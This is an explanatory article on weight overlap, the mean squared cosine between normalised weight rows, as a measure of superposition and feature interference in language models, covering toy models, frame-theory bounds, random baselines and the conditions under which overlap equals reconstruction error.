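# Weight Overlap as a Measure of Superposition and Feature Interference in Language Models

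## Background: features, superposition and interference

Weight overlap measures how far the vectors inside a neural network point along shared directions. To compute it, one scales each vector to length 1, squares the cosine of the angle between every pair, and adds up the results. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the mean squared overlap. In language models, the vectors are usually the rows of the output matrix, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers use weight overlap to estimate, with little computation, how densely a model packs features into a limited number of dimensions and how much those features interfere with one another.

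### From a token to a score for the next one

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The model first looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Interpretability researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream.

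The model's last layer produces a final vector h with m dimensions, which a normalisation step rescales. The output matrix W, also called the language model head or unembedding, has n rows of m entries, one row per token. The score of token i is the inner product w_i · h, where w_i is the token's row, and the softmax function turns the n scores into probabilities for the next token. A token therefore scores high when h points along its row. If two rows point in similar directions, most vectors that raise the score of one token also raise the score of the other.

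The rows far outnumber the dimensions. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions and Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 in 4,096, according to *VASAE* (2026). For the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists a hidden size of 2,880. That is roughly 65 tokens per dimension for GPT-2 small, 31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 for the gpt-oss models.

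Some models reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix, a practice called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters do this, while those of 8 billion and above keep two separate matrices. In a tied model, a token's row is both its input vector and the vector used to score it at the output. In an untied model, the output row is used only for scoring.

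### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents: that a text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. The simplest account gives each feature i a direction w_i in the hidden space and lets the hidden vector be a weighted sum,

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n,

where x_i is the strength of feature i on the present input. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular. An old piece of evidence for it comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen".

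*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects later evidence that features behave as directions, along with exceptions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, strengthening one direction steered the text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. But some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and numbers on a spiral. Whether a feature appears to be a direction can also depend on how it is defined. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear readouts told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the strong claim, that all features are directions, is false, and that the weak claim, that some are, is hard to test. A measure based on angles between directions cannot be applied to features that are not directions.

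If features are directions, a space of m dimensions can hold at most m of them at right angles to each other. In a plane that already holds two perpendicular directions, a third cannot be perpendicular to both. Three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120° apart, and each pair has a cosine of −1/2. However, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions, within any fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with m. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

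The price is interference. Suppose that the directions have length 1 and that one reads feature i by taking the inner product of h with w_i. The result is

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i · w_j).

The first term is the desired value. The remaining terms are interference from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to w_i. Each term raises the reading if its inner product is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative.

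Overlap alone does not make a useful code, because any number of vectors can fit in a small space. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore adopt a definition that requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error.

### The toy model

It was unclear whether training would ever lead a network to accept this interference until Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reuses that network with one feature per row of W, and the formulas below follow the same layout.

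The input x is a list of n feature values. In the original version each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, so a high S means sparse features. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wᵀx,  y = ReLU(Wh + b).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and b is a list of n adjustable offsets. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − y_i)², averaged over inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i. The model has no attention and does not predict the next token. Substituting the first formula into the second gives Wh = WWᵀx = Gx, where G = WWᵀ is the table of inner products, called the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries carry each feature to its own output, and its off-diagonal entries carry it to the outputs of other features.

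Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt a known result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second, a weighted sum of squared overlaps, rises as soon as their directions stop being perpendicular. The best linear solution represents the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the others. Making the features rarer does not change this, because in a linear model a feature that is active alone still adds to the outputs of all the inactive features it overlaps with.

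The ReLU removes much of that spillover. When only one feature is active, negative interference pushes the outputs for inactive features below zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Slightly negative values in b let the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Most of the remaining interference comes from features that are active at the same time, which sparsity makes rare. Keeping interference low therefore requires both the ReLU and sparsity.

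Shi and colleagues work out a case with two features and a single dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features have opposite directions, w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −1, so h = x_1 − x_2, and they are read as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the two then cancel and h = 0. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing only the first feature and always answering 0 for the second gives an error of p, which is larger whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with both features stored and 0.05 with only one. The best linear readout of the same h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

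In the trained toy models, too, the number of features sharing the hidden space grew as the features became sparser.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition began as an explanation for why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. A neuron, in the strict sense, is one coordinate of a layer that applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the neuron's variance. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

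Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features in two dimensions lie along separate axes, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating the pair by 45° gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, however, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back restores the original code without loss. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. For example, correlated features may share a neuron, or training may stop at a good solution that happens to mix features.

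Weight overlap is unaffected by this kind of mixing, which is an advantage. If R is a rotation, then (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so no inner product changes. This matters most in the residual stream, which has no special axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The choice of axes there is therefore arbitrary, and it would affect a count of polysemantic coordinates but not the angles between directions.

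### Why a stand-in is wanted

In the toy model, the experimenter specifies the features, which are the rows of W. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) gives this as the reason superposition is hard to quantify on realistic data, and so uses a synthetic setting with a fixed set of features.

The main tool for estimating the unknown list of features is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It needs a lot of text. The dictionaries for GPT-2 small in *VASAE* used up to 6.4 million token positions. It also doesn't determine how densely features are packed, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance. Two runs that differ only in their random starting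 point can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

Some of this instability may be less serious than it looks. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. This supports the idea of a stable set of underlying features, but Peng and colleagues treat the number of such features as unknown and probably very large.

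The weights, by contrast, can be read in any model whose developer has released them. The output matrix has a known number of rows, each with a known label, and computing the cosines between them requires no text. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature, set n to the vocabulary size and compute the mean squared overlap of the normalised rows. This assumes that tokens can stand in for features, but a model presumably represents many properties that are not single tokens, and the output matrix has no rows for them. Its rows are also vectors for *reading* the hidden state, and in an untied model they need not match the directions along which earlier layers write.

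### Density and interference can come apart

Superposition density, the number of recoverable features per dimension, depends on the decoder as well as the weights. In the one-dimensional code above, a ReLU decoder recovers two features when p is small, while no linear decoder recovers either feature with an error below half its variance. The density is therefore 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one, although the weights and their overlap are the same. Linear decoders also do worse at scale. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the number of dimensions a linear readout needs grows almost with the square of the number of simultaneously active features. For nonlinear methods, it grows roughly in proportion to that number.

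Interference depends on how often features are active, which the angles between them do not measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the same geometric overlap causes a higher loss for a frequent feature than for a rare one. The two opposed directions have a squared cosine of 1 whatever the value of p, but the expected error of the code is 0.0002 at p = 0.01 and 0.08 at p = 0.2. Squaring also discards the sign of the cosine. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) stresses that positive inner products do most of the harm in a toy model with a ReLU, but cosines of −0.3 and 0.3 add the same amount to weight overlap.

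Features with overlapping directions don't interfere if they are read out along suitable directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, and reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.6 of "happy". Reading along (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and reading along (0, 1.25) does the reverse. The squared cosine is 0.36 whichever readouts are used, even though there is only one feature per dimension and the second pair of readouts has no interference.

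## What the sum of squared overlaps measures

### Versions of the score

Researchers compute several numbers from the Gram matrix G = WWᵀ, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same network. The simplest is a raw score, the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of G. In matrix notation this is ‖G − diag(G)‖²_F, where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Weight overlap applies the same formula to rows scaled to unit length, ŵ_i = w_i/|w_i|. Elhage and colleagues use a half-scaled version that gives one number per feature, scaling the row of feature i and leaving the other rows at their trained lengths.

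| Score | Formula | Effect of doubling every row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² | 16 times larger |
| Half-scaled score of feature i | Σ_{j≠i} (ŵ_i · w_j)² | 4 times larger |
| Weight overlap | Σ_{i≠j} (ŵ_i · ŵ_j)² | none |
| Mean squared overlap | weight overlap / (n(n − 1)) | none |

The sums over i ≠ j count each pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i). Some authors count each pair once, which halves the total but doesn't change the mean.

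An inner product is the product of two lengths and a cosine, so the raw score depends on the lengths of the rows as well as the angles between them. Two rows of length 3 with a cosine of 0.1 have an inner product of 0.9, as do two rows of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. Each pair adds 0.81 to the sum, although the first pair is nearly perpendicular and the second is much closer to parallel.

Shrinking the vectors can also make interference look small without any real improvement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give an example with three unit vectors spaced 120° apart in a plane. Reading each feature along its own vector also picks up each of the others with a coefficient of −1/2. Multiplying the three readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest unwanted coefficient to 1/20 in size. But the wanted signals shrink by the same factors, and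 rescaling each readout to return its own feature at full strength brings the largest unwanted coefficient back to 1/2 in size.

However, row lengths also affect a network's outputs. In the toy model, the outputs depend on the raw entries of G. In a language model, a given change in the hidden vector changes a token's score more when the token's row is longer. Scaling the rows removes this information, so the resulting number depends only on angles.

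Some scores depend only on the lengths of the rows. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* measures superposition by ‖W‖²_F/m, the total squared length of the rows per dimension. If every row has length 1, this equals n/m whatever the angles are, so five evenly spaced vectors in a plane get the same score as five copies of one vector. The score makes sense in a toy model where each row's length is close to either 0 or 1, because it is then roughly the number of represented features per dimension.

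### Dropped features

Scaling the rows causes its own problem when the model has dropped some features, because the length of a feature's vector in the toy model shows whether the network represents that feature at all. Liu and colleagues found that with positive weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step, the row lengths clustered near 0 or 1. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a similar split in toy models below a critical width, where some features receive vectors of appreciable length and the rest vanish. Above that width, the model represents every feature.

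Suppose a model has six features and three dimensions. It represents three features with perpendicular rows of length 1 and has dropped the other three, whose leftover rows have length 0.001 and lie along the same three axes. The raw score is 0.000006, which is close to zero, as it should be for a model without superposition. Scaling the small rows to length 1 makes them exact copies of the large ones, and weight overlap becomes 6. Pointing the small rows in other directions would not lower it, since 6 is the minimum for any six unit vectors in three dimensions.

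The remedy is to remove dropped features before scaling and reduce n to match, but this requires a threshold. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* treats a feature as dropped if its vector is shorter than 0.01, while Liu and colleagues use 1/2. The choice made little difference in Liu and colleagues' models because few lengths fell in between. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, select features by performance instead. For example, when they estimate a feature's direction by training a linear classifier, they keep the direction only if the classifier reaches an AUC of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

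### The lower limit

If all rows have length 1 and n exceeds m, weight overlap cannot be zero, and three facts about G give its minimum.

1. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, is n. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues λ of G.
2. The rows have only m entries, so G has rank at most m. At most m of its eigenvalues differ from zero, and none is negative.
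3. The sum of all squared entries of G equals Σλ².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that m numbers with a given sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. Here this means that (Σλ)² ≤ m Σλ², and therefore Σλ² ≥ n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of this total. Subtracting it leaves

weight overlap ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m,

and dividing by n(n − 1) gives the limit for the mean,

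mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

Five unit vectors pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners illustrate the limit, with n = 5 and m = 2. Each vector has two neighbours at 72°, with a squared cosine of 0.095, and two more distant vectors at 144°, with a squared cosine of 0.655. Its four squared cosines add up to 1.5. The total for all five vectors is 7.5, which matches the formula's 5 × 3/2. The mean over the 20 ordered pairs is 7.5/20 = 0.375. No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has a lower total.

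The limit is reached exactly when all m eigenvalues equal n/m. Mathematicians call such a set of unit vectors a unit-norm tight frame. It satisfies WᵀW = (n/m)I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that for any unit vector u, the squared inner products of u with the vectors in the set add up to n/m, so no direction is more crowded than another. For the pentagon, the sum is always 2.5.

Calculating the score from the m × m matrix WᵀW also takes little compute. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that WᵀW has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G, so the squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. For GPT-2 small, G would have about 2.5 billion entries, whereas WᵀW has 589,824.

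Outside machine learning, nearly the same quantity is called the frame potential, which John Benedetto and Matthew Fickus introduced in 2003. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) defines it as the sum of all squared inner products, including each vector's with itself. For unit vectors it equals weight overlap plus n, so the pentagon's frame potential is 12.5. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) compares lowering the potential to letting electric charges on a sphere repel one another. The comparison is loose, because two unit vectors add least to the potential when they are at right angles, and opposite vectors add as much as identical ones.

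*A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) states Benedetto and Fickus's result that every local minimum of the potential is also a global one. The minimisers are perpendicular sets when n is at most m, and tight frames when n is at least m. A tight frame therefore exists for every n that is at least m, and an optimiser that reduces only weight overlap cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

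### The largest overlap

The limit on the mean also limits the worst pair, because the largest of a set of numbers cannot be smaller than their average. Taking the square root gives the Welch bound,

max_{i≠j} |ŵ_i · ŵ_j| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

Lloyd Welch published the bound in 1974 for designing radio signals that share a channel. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest overlap matters more in the toy model than the sum of squares, because the offsets b have to cancel the interference.

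Reaching the Welch bound is harder than reaching the limit on the mean. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) shows that the vectors must form a tight frame and that every pair must also have the same absolute cosine. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame. The three vectors at 120° form one, but the pentagon does not, because its largest absolute cosine is 0.809, above its Welch bound of 0.612.

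An equiangular tight frame of n real vectors in m dimensions can exist only if n ≤ m(m + 1)/2, which allows at most three vectors in a plane. For m = 768 the limit is 295,296, well above the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that a frame of a given size exists.

### Random vectors

The natural baseline is a set of vectors that point in random directions, with no arrangement at all. To find the expected squared cosine of two random unit vectors, rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The squared cosine is then the square of the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the mean is 1/m. The average fourth power of one coordinate is 3/(m(m + 2)), and subtracting the squared mean gives the variance,

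3/(m(m + 2)) − 1/m² = 2(m − 1)/(m²(m + 2)).

For m = 768, individual squared cosines have a mean of 0.001302 and a standard deviation of 0.0018, so their spread is larger than their mean.

For the shape of GPT-2 small, with n = 50,257 and m = 768, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is

(50,257 − 768)/(768 × 50,256) = 0.001282.

Random rows give 0.001302, so the best possible arrangement is only 1.5% better than random. In general, the gap as a share of the random value is (m − 1)/(n − 1), which is 3.2% for the shape of Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% for that of gpt-oss-20b.

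Even so small a gap is detectable above sampling noise. With 1.26 billion pairs, the standard deviation of the mean across random matrices is about 0.00000005, and the gap is nearly 400 times that. But the entire range from random to optimal packing is so narrow that a slight tendency of the rows to cluster would cancel the benefit of a good arrangement.

The largest overlap separates the two cases much better. The largest absolute cosine among that many random pairs should be about 0.22, whereas the Welch bound is 0.036. The variance of the squared overlaps also helps distinguish them, since it is zero in an equiangular tight frame.

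A value close to the limit therefore does not show that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues tested this inference with a related measure that has the same lower limit, the interference that remains when each feature has the best possible linear readout. They generated seven random codes with the shapes of published dictionaries, from 4.5 to 85.3 features per dimension, and all seven came within 0.05% of the limit. The 40 trained matrices they examined, most of them sparse autoencoder dictionaries, were between 0.55% and 20.2% above it. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a language model stayed within 0.65% of the limit, so it was what the language models had learned that moved the dictionaries away from it.

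Plain weight overlap uses the feature vectors themselves as readouts, so random vectors do worse on this measure when n/m is small. Their overlap is about 29% above the limit at 4.5 features per dimension and 1.2% above it at 85.3. Comparing a trained matrix with the limit therefore also requires the value for a random matrix of the same shape.

### Centred rows

The cosine of two rows equals their correlation only if the rows are centred, although authors sometimes call the cosines correlations. A Pearson correlation subtracts from each row the mean of its m entries, which makes the result depend on the choice of axes. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but centring turns them into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose correlation is −1. Rotating the original pair by 45° keeps the cosine at 0 but turns one row into (0.71, 0.71). Centring reduces that row to zeros, so its correlation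 with any other row is undefined. In a space with many dimensions, centring usually changes the result only slightly, and the random baseline rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1). Still, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a measure that depends on them is hard to interpret.

Another kind of centring subtracts the average *row* from every row. Its effect does not depend on the choice of axes, and it can change the score greatly. Suppose rows in 768 dimensions point in random directions except for a shared component that makes up one tenth of each row's squared length. The shared component adds about 0.1 to every pair's cosine. The mean squared overlap rises more than eightfold, from 0.0013 for random directions to 0.0111. Subtracting the average row removes nearly all of the increase.

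The shared component of an output matrix is worth removing because it does not affect the softmax probabilities. Adding the same vector c to every row shifts every token's score by the same amount, c · h, and an equal shift cancels in the softmax. In an untied model, a very long c can therefore raise the uncentred mean squared overlap almost to 1 without changing any prediction. In a tied model, adding c would also change the input vectors.

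Papers differ on whether to subtract the average vector. Pertl and colleagues subtract it for some of their features before estimating how many dimensions the features occupy, and keep it for others. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how similar language models' outputs are, subtracts the average from its text embeddings before measuring their spread. Without this step, the average direction dominated the result.

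### The participation ratio

Weight overlap carries the same information as an effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)²/Σλ².

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes PR as a softer version of rank. If k eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, PR is k. If one of those k then shrinks without reaching zero, PR falls to a value between k − 1 and k.

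For unit rows, Σλ is n. Let q be the mean squared overlap. The squared entries of G add up to n on the diagonal and n(n − 1)q elsewhere, so Σλ² = n + n(n − 1)q. Substituting both sums gives PR = n/(1 + (n − 1)q), or, solved for q,

q = (n/PR − 1)/(n − 1).

If all the vectors lie on one line, PR and q are both 1. If they form a tight frame, PR is m and q is at its lower limit. The rows of a random matrix with GPT-2's shape have a PR of about 756 out of a possible 768, which is equivalent to the 1.5% gap.

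The identity requires rows of length 1. One can also calculate PR from unscaled rows, and the bound that Datta and colleagues give for vectors of unequal length implies that PR still cannot exceed m. But longer rows then affect PR more, and PR no longer determines the average squared cosine.

For a fixed n, the mean squared overlap measures only how evenly the vectors fill the space. For example, six unit vectors in a plane can point to the corners of a regular hexagon, or they can form two groups of three identical vectors, one along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical axis. Both sets are tight frames, with PR = 2 and a weight overlap of 12. In the hexagon, a decoder can identify the active feature if only one is active, but in the second arrangement no decoder can distinguish features that share a direction.

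The fourth powers of the cosines add up to 7.5 for the hexagon and 12 for the stacked vectors, so this sum distinguishes the two arrangements. Welch's paper gave a bound for each even power of the cosines, and the familiar bound is the first, for squares.

The score also doesn't show which features interfere with each other. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so PR is 2.94 and weight overlap is 3.5, just above the lower limit of 3.33. Neither number shows that the coin features never interfere with the hand-game features. Ivanov and colleagues warn that two networks can have similar eigenvalues overall but very different patterns of interference between individual features.

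### Why the mean does not count features

Superposition density is the number of features per dimension. The mean squared overlap rises with this density only while n is fairly close to m. The table gives the values for 768 dimensions.

| Features (n) | Features per dimension | Lowest possible mean | Mean for random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2 | 0.000651 | 0.001302 |
| 7,680 | 10 | 0.001172 | 0.001302 |
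| 50,257 | 65 | 0.001282 | 0.001302 |
| 76,800 | 100 | 0.001289 | 0.001302 |
| 768,000 | 1,000 | 0.001301 | 0.001302 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 features per dimension raises the lowest possible mean by less than 1%, and the random value does not depend on n. For any matrix, trained or not, deleting half of the rows at random does not change the expected mean over pairs, so the mean cannot be a count of features.

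The total grows with n, roughly as n²/m for random or evenly spread vectors. But n is the number of vectors used to calculate the total, so it is already known. For an output matrix, n is the vocabulary size, which the developer chose before training.

Width has a much stronger effect than the number of features. Doubling m from 768 to 1,536 with the same vocabulary halves the random value to 0.000651, so a wider model will have a lower mean squared overlap even if its rows point in random directions. Liu and colleagues found that the mean falls roughly as 1/m in trained language models. A lower mean in a larger model shows that the model has more room, but it isn't evidence that the model has fewer features or arranges them better.

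One can correct for width by multiplying the mean by m, so that random vectors score 1. Pertl and colleagues correct for both n and m with a Welch-normalised overlap,

(q − q_min)/(1/m − q_min),

where q_min is the lower limit and m is the number of dimensions that the features effectively occupy. It is 0 at the limit, 1 for random vectors and higher for vectors that are more crowded than random ones. They designed it for small networks that classify graphs. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, the lower limit is 0.067 and the random value 0.125, so there is a wide range between 0 and 1. With GPT-2's shape the denominator is only 0.00002, and a matrix with twice the random overlap would score about 66.

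## When squared overlap equals reconstruction error

Weight overlap depends only on angles, whereas interference also depends on the feature values and the readout. Under one set of assumptions, the expected reconstruction error is exactly proportional to weight overlap. Relaxing the assumptions changes the formula and sometimes reverses which of two arrangements has the lower error.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

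A linear readout has one vector v_i for each feature and estimates x_i as v_i · h. Let h = Σ x_j w_j + ξ, where the residual ξ contains noise and anything else in the hidden vector that the listed features do not account for. Shi and colleagues split the estimate into three parts:

v_i · h = (v_i · w_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i · w_j) x_j + v_i · ξ.

The readout of feature i consists of the signal, the cross-talk from other features and the effect of the residual. Cross-talk depends on the overlaps between feature i's readout vector v_i and the other features' vectors. If V has rows v_i and W has the feature vectors as rows, these overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of M = VWᵀ. M equals the Gram matrix G only if the readout is tied (V = W).

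### The exact case

Suppose that:

- every row of W has length 1
- the readout is tied
- the feature values have mean zero and the same variance σ², and are uncorrelated
- there is no residual.

The signal term is then exactly x_i, and the error in feature i is its cross-talk, Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i · w_j). Squaring this sum gives a product x_j x_k for every pair of other features. The products of two different features average to zero, because the values are uncorrelated, and each x_j² averages to σ². The expected squared error in feature i is therefore σ² Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)². Adding up all the features gives

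expected total error = σ² Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² = σ²‖G − I‖²_F,

which is σ² times weight overlap. The lower limit on overlap then becomes a lower limit on error, σ²n(n − m)/m.

Even at this limit, the readout can be poor. The pentagon has an error of 7.5σ², while outputting 0 for all five features gives only 5σ². A tied linear readout of unit vectors has a larger error than outputting 0 whenever n is more than 2m, however well the vectors are arranged. For a matrix of random rows with the shape of GPT-2 small's embedding matrix, the readout's error is about 65 times that of outputting 0. Making the features rarer reduces both errors by the same factor.

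### A fixed number of active features

Sparsity does help when one looks at a single reading. Suppose that each input has K active features, chosen at random, and that their values are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Any given feature is active with probability K/n, so its overall variance is Kσ²/n. Putting this into the formula, with q for the mean squared overlap, gives

expected total error = Kσ²(n − 1)q.

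The average error per feature is therefore very close to Kσ²q. For random rows, q is 1/m, so the error is about Kσ²/m. With 20 active features in 768 dimensions, the typical cross-talk on a reading is 16% of the typical size of an active feature, so an active feature usually stands out clearly.

The total is still large because the readout makes a small error on each of the 50,257 features. A nonlinear readout that sets small readings to zero can avoid most of these errors, but a linear one cannot.

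### Side effects of an intervention

Researchers sometimes change the strength of a feature inside a model to see how the output responds. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives a bound on the unwanted effects of such changes, and the bound uses the mean squared overlap directly.

In their setting, a matrix A converts feature values x into output scores, which a softmax converts into probabilities. An ideal model would use the scores Ax, but the actual model recovers the features with a tied readout, so its scores are AGx. An intervention that adds δ to feature j changes the reading of every other feature k by δ(w_k · w_j), and the squared changes sum to δ² Σ_{k≠j} (w_k · w_j)². The average of this sum over all j is δ²(n − 1)q.

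To get from readings to outputs, Miller and colleagues use two limits. A can lengthen a vector by at most a factor ‖A‖, and the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their scores. With K active features as above, the expected squared distance between the ideal and actual outputs, averaged over j, is at most

½ ‖A‖² (n − 1) q (Kσ² + δ²).

The term with Kσ² bounds the mismatch that exists before the intervention, and the term with δ² bounds what the intervention adds.

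This result explains why lower overlap should make interventions cleaner, but we can learn little from it about the size of the effect. For a sparse autoencoder with the dimensions Miller and colleagues use in their experiments (65,536 features, 2,304 dimensions and K = 20), (n − 1)q is at least 27.4. If ‖A‖ and σ are both 1, the bound is at least 274 even with δ = 0, but the squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2.

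Miller and colleagues also ran a small numerical test with 12 vectors in 8 dimensions, comparing mean squared overlaps of 0.071, 0.138 and 0.855. Lower overlap reduced the mismatch, although the bounds were not tight. Because the bound is an average over features, an intervention on a feature with a near-duplicate may have much larger side effects than expected from q.

### Choosing the best linear readout

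Now let V differ from W, keeping the other assumptions. The expected error becomes σ²‖M − I‖²_F. Because M = VWᵀ passes through only m dimensions, its rank is at most m, while the n × n identity matrix has rank n. The best approximation of rank m leaves a squared difference of n − m, so the smallest possible error is

σ²(n − m).

Any W whose rows span all m dimensions has this same minimum error, whether its vectors are evenly spread, random or stacked on a few axes, and whatever their weight overlap. So under these assumptions, weight overlap gives no information about the error of the best linear readout.

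At a tight frame, the tied error is σ²n(n − m)/m, which is n/m times this minimum. For the pentagon, the best readout reduces the error from 7.5σ² to 3σ², but only by shrinking the readings. The best readout of a tight frame is V = (m/n)W, which has the same directions as the tied readout. For the pentagon, it multiplies every reading by 0.4, so the signal and the cross-talk shrink together and their ratio stays the same. For a tight frame of GPT-2 small's shape, each reading from the best readout would contain only 1.5% of the feature's true value.

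When the vectors do not form a tight frame, the best readout can also change direction. For the "cat" and "happy" vectors, whose cosine is 0.6, the readouts that remove all the cross-talk have length 1.25, so they amplify noise. If the residual is independent noise with variance τ² in each dimension, the total error is 0.72σ² + 2τ² with the tied readouts and 3.125τ² with the readouts that remove cross-talk. Removing the cross-talk therefore lowers the total error only if τ² is less than 0.64σ².

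### Unequal frequencies and correlated features

Real features differ in how often and how strongly they are active. If feature j has variance σ_j², the tied error is

Σ_{i≠j} σ_j² (w_i · w_j)².

Each squared overlap is now weighted by the variance of the interfering feature. If some features matter more to the task, their errors need a second weight.

When features have unequal variances, an arrangement with more weight overlap can have a lower reconstruction error. Suppose a plane holds four features, one with variance 1 and three with variance 0.1. Any tight frame of four vectors has a weight overlap of 4, the minimum, and an error of 1.3. If the high-variance feature instead lies alone on the horizontal axis and the other three share the vertical axis, weight overlap rises to 6 but the error falls to 0.6, because the high-variance feature no longer interferes with the others. Liu and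 colleagues similarly note that equal angles between all the vectors are not optimal in their toy model, because important features may benefit from smaller overlaps.

Correlations add the products that averaged to zero in the exact case. For feature i, the extra error is

Σ_{j≠k} (w_i · w_j)(w_i · w_k) Cov(x_j, x_k),

where j and k run over the other features. These terms can be positive or negative. Suppose that w_i has inner products of 0.6 and −0.6 with the vectors of two other features. If these two features always have equal values, their contributions cancel and there is no error. If they always have opposite values, the error is 1.44σ². The squared overlaps add up to 0.72 in both cases.

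If the feature values are correlated strongly enough, a linear readout can be exact. Shi and colleagues note that the values may vary only within a subspace that the readout can recover, in which case the bound σ²(n − m) does not apply.

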